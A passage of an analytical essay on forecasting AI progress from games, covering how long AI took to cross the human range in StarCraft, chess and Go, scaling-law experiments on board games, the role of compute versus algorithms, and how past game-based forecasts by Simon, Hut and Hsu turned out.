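Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the start of the crossing to 1998, when the first StarCraft came out, because programmers told him that a simple program could already beat a novice. He dates the end to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa. But they played StarCraft II, a different game that came out in 2010, and DeepMind announced its StarCraft II project in November 2016. The crossing therefore took 21 years counted from the first game or eight counted from the second, and the serious effort took about two. A crossing time includes years when hardly anyone was working on the problem as well as years of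 well-funded work.

It is also unclear what AlphaStar was better at. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could give commands, and in its second game it averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270. But Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game, when he flicked back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came during battles. In 15 recorded games between human professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had passed 450. AlphaStar's lowest five-second peak in a win over MaNa was just under 500, with no wasted clicks.

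AlphaStar could also see the whole map in those games, apart from areas hidden from both players, while MaNa had to move a camera. In a later game, DeepMind gave a less-trained version a similar camera, and MaNa won by exploiting an obvious flaw in how it managed its units. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won the earlier games through speed, although he found this harder to establish than its critics supposed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* objected that people can physically click that fast but are slowed down by working out what to do. On that view, quick play is part of the skill, as in speed chess.

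DeepMind then let a slower version play anonymously on the European servers. It placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, or roughly the top 135, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Players who thought they had faced it posted recordings in which it walled itself into its own base or stuck to a failing plan. So AlphaStar was still within the human range in 2019 when it played at roughly human speed.

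### From slow games to slow general AI

Katja Grace, who wrote several of these reconstructions, had already used such histories to forecast the progress of general AI in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She noted that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner to champion and backgammon programs about two, and that machine translation and driving also seemed to be improving gradually. Fewer tasks passed through the human range in only years, and the clearest examples were easy ones like arithmetic. She inferred that general AI would also need some time to get from minimum-wage work to AI research. If a general system combines many skills, and each moves slowly through the human range at different times, overall performance shouldn't jump. She also saw no reason for general methods to progress faster than narrow ones.

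The time AI takes to cross the human range is the width of that range divided by the speed of progress. Chess programs covered about 2,050 Elo points in 49 years, or about 42 a year. Grace's inference could therefore fail if general AI has a narrower range to cross or progresses faster.

Her own doubts were mostly about speed. She acknowledged that Go, chess, poker and backgammon are similar enough that they could all be exceptions, and that hardware may have driven progress in games while algorithms or training data drive general AI. She also suspected that brains gain more from extra size than chess programs do from extra hardware. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, while she roughly estimated that doubling a brain's size would add 300.

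Her estimate starts from brain size, which varies among people with a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations (ln 2 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 6.9). Brain size correlates with intelligence at about 1/3, so seven standard deviations of brain size correspond to roughly two of intelligence. One standard deviation in chess strength is about 300 points, and if intelligence contributes half, two standard deviations of intelligence add 300 points. At that rate, seven doublings would cover the human range in chess, whereas a chess program would need 34 to 68.

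Grace called each of the correlations problematic, and the calculation is weak evidence. It applies a correlation far outside the data, since nobody has a brain seven standard deviations larger than average, and a correlation between people doesn't show what enlarging a brain would do. The chess figure also varies. A thread on a computer-chess forum, *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling*, gives a much smaller gain for today's best programs, which draw most of their games against each other.

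A reader commenting under Grace's article raised a better objection, that the width of the range reflects practice as well as talent. Chess champions have thousands of hours more practice than beginners. The commenter compared this to giving a generally trained language model further training on questions about British history. AI might take 20 years to cover the gap between the two versions' scores, even though their general ability is the same. Competitive games may even be popular because practice helps so much. Measuring the range of general intelligence would require comparing people with the same amount of practice, or none.

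This seriously weakens any inference about general intelligence. It weakens a forecast about jobs much less, since an AI system that replaces a researcher has to match a trained one. It also suggests that Grace's figure of 300 points is too high. If practice explains most of the difference between chess players, intelligence explains less than half, and a bigger brain adds fewer points.

### Is the human range narrow?

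Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had argued that people misjudge the range of human intelligence because they only compare people with each other. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws a scale that extends far to the right, with a mouse, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, describes the forecast that people draw from such pictures, which is that AI will pass very quickly from the level of the dullest humans to that of the brightest because human brains are nearly identical in design.

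Scott Alexander compared this argument with Grace's data in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He had found Yudkowsky convincing and had used Go as support. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old, and by September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. However, those six months are counted from just below the top of the human range, not from the bottom like the decades in Grace's data.

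Alexander tried several ways to reconcile the two. One was that brains did not evolve for chess and so play it inefficiently, like a gaming computer doing sums on a calculator built out of Minecraft blocks. The worst human players would then be close to the worst possible, and strong players would be those who can use more of the brain's real power. He rejected this as a full explanation because brains did evolve the abilities used in driving, yet self-driving cars had seemed to stall between the worst and the best human drivers.

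Another possible explanation is that programs are far better than people at some component skills and far worse at others, so their average falls in the human range. AlphaStar fits this description well. Alexander accepted that this happens but found it strange that the average should fall there so often. The puzzle also depends on the average being meaningful. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that saying intelligence grows exponentially requires first ranking intelligences along one line.

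Alexander tentatively leaned toward the view that the human range is enormous. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters. He thought this gap was about as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimp's, though by his own figures the second gap is somewhat larger, at 550 cubic centimeters or more. Others have defended a wide range using evidence about performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range is substantial compared with the range of intelligence below it, and *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* observes that on many tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than one might think.

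Yudkowsky's scale measures how much brains differ in design, while Grace's histories measure how many years programmers needed to get from one person's results to another's. Forecasters need to know the years, and differences in brain design are little guide to them. Measured in years, the games are evidence against a narrow human range. They don't establish how fast AI progresses in other domains, and the pace for general-purpose models turned out to be very different.

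### Crossing times of general-purpose models

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent cases in which large language models passed human experts. It concludes that in these cases the move from well below expert level to expert level or above repeatedly took one to two years. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also found that on some recent tests models went quickly from poor results to beating human subjects.

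GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, is one of the clearest cases of AI passing through the human range. Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized themselves, and the best model scored 39%. About a year later the best score was around 88%. In mathematics, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which met the silver-medal standard. Experts had first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems ran for days. In 2025 a general-purpose DeepMind model worked in ordinary language within the time limit and scored 35, a certified gold-medal result.

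The recent crossings cover only the upper part of the human range. One started with a model that scored 39% on doctoral-level science and another with a silver medalist, neither of which was a beginner. The fact that these crossings took less time than the 49 years for chess therefore does not by itself refute Grace.

GPQA scores can be roughly converted to Elo points by treating each question as an opponent of equal strength and applying the S-curve behind Elo ratings. Going from 39% to the experts' 74% then takes about 260 points, an eighth of the distance chess programs had to cover. Going from 39% to 88% in a year is a gain of about 420 points, ten times the yearly pace of chess programs. At that speed, crossing a range as wide as the one in chess would take about five years. It would take ten at 206 points a year, the rate Hilton's model gives for a time horizon that doubles every seven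 months. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates because the scales differ, and correcting for lucky guesses and uneven question difficulty on GPQA would raise the calculated gain. Still, general-purpose models seem to cross the human range several times faster than chess programs did, though not fifty times faster.

End points have also become a problem again. In a study of 304 difficult medical cases, an AI system from a group with ties to Microsoft got 80 to 85.5% right and 21 physicians averaged 20%, but the physicians were generalists working without search engines or colleagues. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Margondai and colleagues take these results from a 2025 survey, and agents have improved since, but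 the results show that a single domain can have several crossing dates.

Any list of completed crossings also leaves out domains where AI has not yet passed through the human range, so its average crossing time is too short as a forecast for a new domain. A list made in 1980 would have omitted chess, and one made today would omit housework. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

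Grace meant the range from minimum-wage work to AI research, and the closest test of it is GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals judged the best model of 2025 to be as good as or better than human experts on just under half of the tasks, roughly triple the performance of the 2024 generation. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the graders only partly agreed with each other. If the trend is even roughly right, the decades that chess took are a poor guide to how long general AI will need. Her argument that overall performance wouldn't jump suddenly has held up much better, since the gains came over successive generations of models.

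### When a human and an engine together beat the engine

For some years after chess engines became stronger than any human, a player working with an engine (a team called a centaur) could still beat the engine alone. Forecasters now use the length of that period to estimate how long people will be able to improve on AI's work in other fields.

Sources differ on when chess players with computers stopped outperforming computers alone. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*, which relies on the economist Tyler Cowen, says that in 2008 a human with a computer was generally better than a computer alone in a 90-minute game, but that this was becoming less and less true. The advantage seems to have lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which reviews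 a 2018 database, describes opening research as joint work by human and engine, though it says comparing the best human with an engine stopped making sense after 2005.

Part of the dispute is over what the human contributed. Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that the human usually decided which engine to trust when several disagreed, rather than adding chess judgment. Engines later became so strong that choosing between them stopped being worthwhile. It became useful again when strong engines with very different designs appeared, such as Stockfish and AlphaZero, but now a program makes the choice. So human chess judgment may have lost its value well before centaurs stopped winning.

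The estimated date when humans could no longer improve on engines also depends on which engines are compared. Naroditsky's *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes a test of whether a grandmaster could help a weaker engine match a stronger one. That is easier than improving the stronger engine, so a forecaster who confuses the two will set the date too late. Among the strongest engines, where most games are draws, a human who raised an engine's score from 50% to 51% might need hundreds or thousands of games to prove it.

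In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that software engineers and AI were in a "centaur phase" that might be very brief, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. He cited chess as a precedent, saying that 15 to 20 years earlier a human checking an engine's moves could beat an engine alone, but that engines had since surpassed such teams.

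The chess record supports this order of events more strongly than it supports calling the period "brief". The period lasted at least 11 years, from Deep Blue's win in 1997 to 2008, when centaurs were still ahead. That is longer than the ten-year maximum that the writer Gwern claims, in *Gwern about centaurs*, for any useful pairing of human and machine. To apply the chess interval to programming, a forecaster would also have to say which event in programming corresponds to Deep Blue's win.

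A commenter there objected that one can't generalize to all human activity from games with limited moves and no hidden information. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had happily generalized from chess while human-computer teams ("centaurs") were winning. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it doesn't answer the objection. The rules of chess define winning, whereas a programmer often has to find out what the customer wants, and people could keep doing that part of the work after AI does the rest.

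Other evidence suggests that the period when people working with AI outperform AI alone could be shorter than in chess, or absent. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone, citing a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's, and results varied widely. But where AI is already better than people and they wrongly overrule it, the team does worse than the AI alone from the start.

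## Experiments on scaling in games and other tasks

Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, but that figure reflects faster hardware, better programming and changes in how many people were working on the game. Researchers can separate the effect of computing power, or compute, from the other causes by training many programs with one method and varying only the compute. To apply the results to another task, a forecaster needs to know whether the two tasks share the shape of the curve that relates performance to compute, its slope, or neither. If they share only the shape, researchers still have to measure the slope in the target domain with at least a few training runs.

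### From small Hex boards to larger ones

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, ran this experiment on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Hex is convenient because its rules are the same for any board size. Jones used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and the AlphaZero algorithm, in which a neural network learns a game by playing only against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. This search produces stronger moves than the network would choose alone, and the network then trains on the resulting games.

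Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The agents played each other, 1,024 games per pairing, and Jones computed Elo ratings from the results. He anchored the ratings to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so a rating of zero means perfect play on every board.

For each board size, Jones kept only the best rating reached at each level of training compute. The resulting curve starts flat, because agents with very little training play no better than at random. It then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and goes flat again at perfect play. The fitted formula for the climb is

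$$R = 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

where R is the Elo rating, C the training compute in arithmetic operations and b the width of the board. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points on every board. Setting R to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play, which rises by a factor of 10<sup>430/510</sup>, or about 7, each time the board gets one row wider.

Jones fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and compared its predictions with the curves later found on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank exponentially as Jones added more small boards to the fit. Jones reports this error only as residual variance on a graph, so forecasters can't quote a figure in Elo points from the paper.

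Jones also rated every agent by its games against a single top agent, and comparing the two sets of ratings gives some idea of how far to trust the formula beyond the data. The second set produced noisier curves of the same shape, with a slope of 600 points instead of 510, and each extra row needed nearly 10 times the compute instead of 7. The two fits differ by a factor of three in the compute they predict for perfect play on a 9 × 9 board, and would differ by a factor of about 75 on a 19 × 19 board. As with the cost forecasts of Farmer and Lafond, a modest error in the slope matters most far from the data.

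The flat start of the curve is awkward for anyone forecasting a new domain. A forecaster who had only cheap runs on a large board would see random play at every budget and could not tell a hard task from an unlearnable one. The smaller boards show that a climb is coming and roughly where it starts. (Exactly where is less certain. Jones writes that the compute needed to beat random play quadruples with each board size, but the fitted parameters imply that it only doubles.)

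Jones also found that training compute can substitute for compute used during play. The agents described so far all searched trees of 64 positions before each move. When Jones varied the search on the 9 × 9 board from 1 position to 512, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in compute during play. In the middle of the range, then, a program that searches fifteen times as much as an equally trained rival should lead by about 500 points. Forecasters who count only training compute will miss such a lead and misjudge any target domain whose developers divide compute differently between training and use.

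### Other games have other slopes

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on two more games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright board and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and they end every turn by rotating one quarter of the board. Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until the agents approached perfect play.

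They express the slope as an exponent. With γ for playing strength, on the scale whose logarithm gives the Elo rating,

$$\gamma \propto C^{\alpha}, \qquad R = 400\,\log_{10}\gamma$$

and ten times the compute adds 400α points. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, although Connect Four allows at most 7 moves per turn and Pentago up to 288. Neumann and Gros suggest that there may be classes of games that share an exponent. Two games are thin evidence for a class, however, and the other games they considered don't belong to it. They measured an exponent of 0.37 in Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, and calculated one of about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data.

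| Game | Exponent α | Elo points per tenfold compute | Doublings of compute for 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | 7 |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 15 |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 15 |
| Oware | 0.37 | 150 | 22 |

If compute doubles every year, a forecaster who uses the slope from Hex to forecast progress in Connect Four will expect a program to gain 1,000 points in seven years. The actual time is fifteen years. Pentago's slope would have given the correct forecast, but nothing about the games' rules or sizes shows in advance that Pentago is the right game to use.

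The Hex exponent also weakens the match between Hex results and a toy model that Jones credits to Paul Christiano. In the model, each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore wins two-thirds of games, the same rate as in Hex. Neumann and Gros point out that this rate corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1. With an exponent of 1.3, the stronger agent would win about 71% of games, and with 0.55, about 59%. Jones had treated the match as a coincidence until someone checked other games, and Connect Four and Pentago don't show it.

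Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap between Hex and their own games. The games themselves may account for it, but the training also differed. Jones varied both the width and the depth of the networks, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. Jones also wrote a new version of AlphaZero for small boards and found that it worked best with an exploration setting of about 1/16. Neumann and Gros used a setting of 2 and deliberately left nearly everything at the defaults of a public software package. The measured slopes depend on both the game and the training method, and nobody has yet separated the two effects. Neumann and Gros say that their exact exponents matter less than the existence of a power law, and note that the first published exponents for language models changed after other researchers tuned the training better.

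The same trained agents can have different scaling slopes on different tests. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) varied how randomly their trained Connect Four agents chose among good moves in the games used to rate them. More randomness led to different board positions, and the slope of Elo against network size also changed, over a range in which the agents were as likely as before to pick the best move. The slope changed because the test did, not the agents' skill, and real tests differ from one another far more than these did.

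In their 2022 paper, Neumann and Gros also extrapolated from small games to Go and chess. Combining their laws for compute and network size, they calculated that the best network size grows as compute to the power of about 0.62. By that rule, the networks in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. The long flat ends of DeepMind's training curves are consistent with this, since a network that is too small stops improving early. But the result depends heavily on which small game supplies the exponent, and with Oware's 0.49 the shortfall is much smaller. Neumann and Gros also warn that Go and chess have much bigger boards and that DeepMind used a different kind of network.

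### Games in which bigger networks play worse

The shape of the curve can also differ between games. In Oware, small and medium networks followed the usual straight line, but the largest ones played worse than smaller ones. A large network can represent any strategy a smaller one can, so it should play at least as well. In 2022 Neumann and Gros suspected that the input format was the cause, because the network received Oware positions as whole numbers of seeds instead of the yes-or-no entries used for the other games.

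By 2024 they had found the same reversal in checkers and had a different explanation, based on how often each position comes up. In a game like Connect Four the possibilities keep branching, so early positions recur often and late ones are rare. Games of Oware and checkers converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most common in the training data. The larger networks got better at judging these endings and worse at judging the early positions, where games are usually decided. The reversal and the unusual position counts occur in the same two games, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Oware agents trained with other settings achieved higher ratings, so the largest agents hadn't simply reached perfect play.

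This matters for forecasting because earlier results don't show that a reversal is coming. Someone who had seen results from only the smaller Oware networks would have extrapolated a straight line and been wrong about the next larger size.

The 2024 paper also examines a theory that would let forecasters calculate a slope without training anything. In many collections of data, including ordinary text, the n-th most common item appears with a frequency proportional to 1/n<sup>α</sup>, a pattern known as Zipf's law. (This α is a different quantity from the compute exponent.) The theory, proposed for language models by Michaud and colleagues, holds that a network learns many small separate skills, the most frequently needed first, and that each takes up a fixed amount of its capacity. In a network with N parameters, the error above an unavoidable minimum then falls as

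$$L - L_\infty \propto \frac{1}{N^{\alpha-1}}$$

In games, the frequency of positions seems to affect the slope, but forecasters can't yet calculate the slope by counting frequencies in the target's data. Neumann and Gros found that board positions follow Zipf's law and that agents learn the most common positions best, even though these tend to come early in the game and are the hardest to solve. But the exponent α was between 0.8 and 1.0 in their games, and the formula predicts improvement with size only when α is above 1. When they changed α by altering the randomness of play, the slope also changed, but not linearly as the theory predicts.

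### Text, images and video

Researchers found scaling laws for language models before they found them for games. Jones reports that Henighan and colleagues then showed that the same kind of law holds for several types of generated data, including video, with coefficients that vary by type. Apart from Oware and checkers, the board games also share a common curve shape but have different slopes.

An exponent of 0.55 in Connect Four is not comparable with one from language, because work on text usually measures the loss, which is how badly a model predicts held-out data, whereas the game studies measure wins. When Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four agents on random positions labeled by a perfect solver, the loss did not follow a power law. As network size increased, the loss in judging who was winning fell slightly and then rose, even though the agents' Elo ratings climbed in a straight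 line. A forecaster who can predict how a model's loss will fall in text or video therefore still needs to find out how loss relates to success on the milestone.

### Five fields and their computers

Controlled experiments cover small problems and a few years at most. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked instead at the historical record in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they collected past systems, noted how well each performed and how much compute it used, and fitted a straight line:

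$$\text{performance} = a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

The coefficient b is the gain from ten times the compute. R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for, and from it they conclude that computing power explains 49 to 94% of the improvement. The last two columns of the table come from their own check, in which they related changes in performance between successive data points to changes in compute.

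| Field | Gain per tenfold compute | R² | Gain, using changes only | R², using changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 93 Elo | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 209 Elo | 24% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 0.21 °F | 37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 points | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points | 18% |

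All five fields needed exponentially more compute for steady gains, so they again share the shape of the trend. Hsu also needed chess and Go to share a slope for his forecast. Their slopes appear to match, but not when only changes are compared. The estimates are then 93 and 209 points, with standard errors of 55 and 37, so this difference is uncertain too. The two studies of compute also used different units, positions searched per second for chess and arithmetic operations per second for Go.

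The main problem is that anything that rose steadily over the same decades would fit nearly as well as compute. Suppose that ten times the compute really adds b points, that compute grows by g factors of ten a year, and that better programming adds s points a year regardless of hardware. Performance then rises by bg + s points a year, and a regression on compute alone finds a slope of

$$b + \frac{s}{g}$$

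In chess, compute grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (g = 0.14). Suppose a tenfold increase in compute added 135 points and better programming added 15 points a year. The regression slope would be 135 + 15/0.14 ≈ 242 points per tenfold increase in compute. R² would be close to 100% if both trends were smooth, even though programming had produced 44% of the gain. The error also grows when a forecaster applies the slope to a field where compute grows faster. If compute there rose tenfold every year, the forecaster would predict a gain of 242 points a year, but the program would gain 150.

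Protein folding allows a direct check on the effect of compute alone. Only five systems in the historical data reported their compute, and they included both versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which used a new method as well as more compute. Thompson and colleagues therefore added data from Rosetta@home, a project that ran one program with increasing compute and changed nothing else. On the hardest proteins, ten times the compute raised the score by 0.003, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.3 points out of 100. In their text, they give the gain as 3%. The gain in the historical data was 6.7 points, so 3 points would be less than half of it and 0.3 points about a twentieth.

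The oil result has a different weakness in that it depends on two large opposing trends, which can fit a short record closely even when neither is well measured. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would have raised its drilling success rate by over 200 points, an impossible amount. The fit offsets this with an assumed decline of 14 points every year, at constant compute, as the easy wells ran out.

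Thompson and colleagues know that correlation isn't causation and rest their case on other evidence. Before it gets money for a bigger computer, the US weather agency NOAA runs experiments to test whether a longer calculation improves a forecast. Owners are also unlikely to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that didn't help. They add that the check on changes is harsh because it misses any benefit that arrives after programmers have adapted to new hardware. This evidence gives good reason to believe that compute improves performance, but it doesn't show that compute produced 88% of the progress in chess. The paper itself cites an estimate that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have matched Kasparov, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware.

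### How much came from better algorithms

In an earlier report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) tried to measure the contribution of software separately. She compared programs on fixed hardware where such data existed, and elsewhere subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution. The six domains were satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), the games of chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Where she could estimate both, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

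Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year, and the noisy data were consistent with hardware causing half of that. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year, and hardware was also responsible for about half of that gain. The split was similar in the physics simulations. In one kind of linear programming, a method of planning under constraints, better algorithms had made programs 3,300 times faster by 2004, and hardware had made them 1,600 times faster. Algorithms then brought little improvement until 2011.

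The yearly rates of improvement varied much more. Programs for satisfiability problems improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, while some planning algorithms doubled in speed every year. At most, the rough balance between hardware and software carries over between these domains. A forecaster could use that balance to correct a slope like the one for chess, but not to estimate the rate of progress in a new domain.

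Even the balance may be partly an effect of which examples people choose to publish. Grace took the physics data from a report that seemed intended to win support for large simulations, and the fastest planning example from a talk about how much the field had achieved. The satisfiability problems show how large this effect can be. In records that a researcher selected to illustrate progress, the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, far faster than 5 to 15% a year. The same records include a problem that no program had solved within 3,000 seconds by 2001. Extrapolating from one of these problems to the other would have given a badly wrong forecast, although both belong to the same domain and the same kinds of program attempted them.

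Grace's findings on machine learning are her most dated. She described steeply diminishing gains in accuracy, with some recent acceleration in vision. AI Impacts later added a warning that progress in machine learning had generally sped up by 2017.

Her data on games also show that ratings don't always rise in a straight line with each doubling of compute. In the 1970s, experimenters played versions of the chess program Belle against each other that differed only in how far they looked ahead. Each extra level of search needed about six times the speed and added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. That is about 260 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the historical slope of 242. Above 2000 the gains shrank, and later engines gained only 30 to 60 points per doubling, or 100 to 200 per tenfold increase. Go programs gained about 100 points per doubling in the middle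 of their range, more than the historical regression suggests, and progressively less as they got stronger. A regression over time averages these declining gains, so it doesn't exaggerate the effect of compute at every level of play. A forecaster interested in the best programs needs the slope at the highest ratings.

### From an experiment to a date

A controlled experiment can establish that compute causes an improvement, because the experimenter changes nothing else. It also shows how the improvement depends on the size of the problem, as long as only the size changes. All of Jones's Hex boards had the same rules, a program that could determine the winner, and a perfect player to measure against. Going from a 7 × 7 board to a 9 × 9 one is a small change compared with going from Hex to Go, and going to a task whose results a program can't judge is a larger change still.

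The history of Hex also shows that a scaling law may be of little help in predicting when a milestone will be reached. Jones's program learned to play almost perfectly on the 9 × 9 board in just under three hours on a single graphics card. The two sets of fitted parameters imply that it would need roughly 6 or 12 days for an 11 × 11 board. Yet Jones writes that computers passed human players on large boards only in 2020, after sustained work by games researchers. If a few days on one card would have been enough for a fairly large board, researchers probably lacked methods rather than hardware. A forecaster in 2010 who knew exactly how computing power would grow would still have had to guess when someone would invent AlphaZero and try it on Hex.

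## Forecasts made from games and how they turned out

Some forecasters published guesses based on games, and most of the dates they predicted have passed. Each forecast needs separate scores for its date and its mechanism.

### A chess champion by 1967

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years, which Herbert Simon had read to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. They predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

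Little of Simon and Newell's evidence came from chess. The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) mention a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw that discovered proofs of theorems. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and one machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Several programs could play chess at a rudimentary level. Simon and Newell connected these fields with a theory that people solve hard problems using heuristics, or rules of thumb, which programmers had begun to give to computers. They chose ten years because of "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", but did not carry over a measured rate of progress from one field to another.

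A contemporary quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed at the prediction because he knew too much about chess. He believed that it rested on a chess program by Newell, Simon and Shaw. If so, the source domain was partly chess itself. The Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* describes the game a computer could play at the time as amateurish.

Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). The win came 29 and a half years after the deadline and did not make Deep Blue world champion.

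Simon and Newell were also wrong about the mechanism. Hsu wrote in IEEE Spectrum that chess programs designed to think like people never really made progress, and that brute force took over in the late 1970s. Hsu built brute-force machines, so he was not a neutral source, but the hardware figures support him. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second). The IBM computer that ran the first full chess program in 1958 ran at a fraction of one MIPS. Better programming could have made up for part of that difference, but probably not a factor of several million.

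The prediction about theorems may have come true in 1996, when a program called EQP proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. If that theorem counts as important, the first two predictions came true within a year of each other, both about 29 years late. Simon and Newell would then have been right to expect theorem proving and chess to advance together, but wrong by a factor of four about the pace. This is only one pair of events, though, and people can argue about what "important" means.

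In an email printed in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. Calling them successful is defensible only if one ignores the ten-year deadline, which was the part of the forecast that made it possible to check.

### A hundred years for Go

Eleven weeks after Deep Blue's win, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, who thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Until 2000, a foundation in Taipei offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion.

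These sceptics also based their forecasts on chess, but they expected the limits of chess methods to apply to Go, for two reasons. A Go player has about 200 moves to choose from, compared with 35 in chess, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster. Go positions are also hard to evaluate, because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies.

The first reason does not justify a wait of a century. By the newspaper's figures, a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead. Cutting that to three minutes requires a machine about 280,000 times as fast, or 18 doublings in speed. Moravec estimated that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, 18 doublings take 36, 27 or 18 years, so a fast enough machine would arrive between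 2015 and 2033.

The forecast that Go would take a century therefore assumed that a program had to evaluate positions well, and that programmers could teach it to do so only slowly. David Fotland had written about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas into his program, The Many Faces of Go. He called brute force "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said that a program had to "play smart like a person".

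In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. Hut's forecast was off by about 81 years. Fotland gave no date in the article, but he was largely right about the mechanism, since AlphaGo did rely on recognizing patterns. A win at Go had looked so distant because patterns were hard to write by hand, but AlphaGo learned them from games instead.

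### Hsu's arithmetic

Hsu's 2007 forecast addressed the same two obstacles. He dealt with the number of moves through pruning, which means skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. If a player has b moves to choose from and the program looks d plies ahead, a full search visits about b<sup>d</sup> positions. Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as another is certain to be better. Null-move pruning drops a line if the side that is ahead would still be ahead after skipping a turn. By Hsu's estimates, the first method and then both together reduce the number of positions as follows:

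$$b^{d} \;\to\; b^{d/2} \;\to\; b^{d/4}$$

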